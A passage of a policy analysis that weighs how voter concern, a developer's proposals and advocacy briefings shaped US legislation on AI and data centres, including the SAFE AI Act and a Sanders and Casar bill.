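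Voters' motives are hard to separate, though. In NBC's November exit poll, someone worried about extinction and someone worried about electricity prices could both have said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Members and aides in both parties say that before September, many legislators had paid attention to AI only because of public anger about data centres. The election result is therefore good evidence that voters want something done, but weak evidence that they voted to prevent loss of control.

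Insiders' influence is easier to see in the bills. The SAFE AI Act contains versions of Amodei's proposals for embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement, although its evaluators would work for the government. Its sponsors may not have taken these ideas from him, since researchers had discussed similar measures before, but it would be surprising if such a prominent request from a leading developer had made no difference.

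The effect of earlier briefings is the hardest to isolate. In a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished, the policy adviser Sam Silverman said that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. He may be right about most individual members, because few attended when Bengio and Russell testified to senators in 2023, and most of ControlAI's meetings in Washington had been with staff.

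Those meetings could have helped less visibly, by giving staffers enough knowledge to respond quickly when the news came. The bills offer little proof of this. The Sanders and Casar bill sets its threshold at the same number of calculations that ControlAI proposed for licences, but European Union law already used that number. With a list of who attended which meetings, researchers could compare how quickly briefed and unbriefed offices called for action after 8 September, although selection bias would affect that comparison too.
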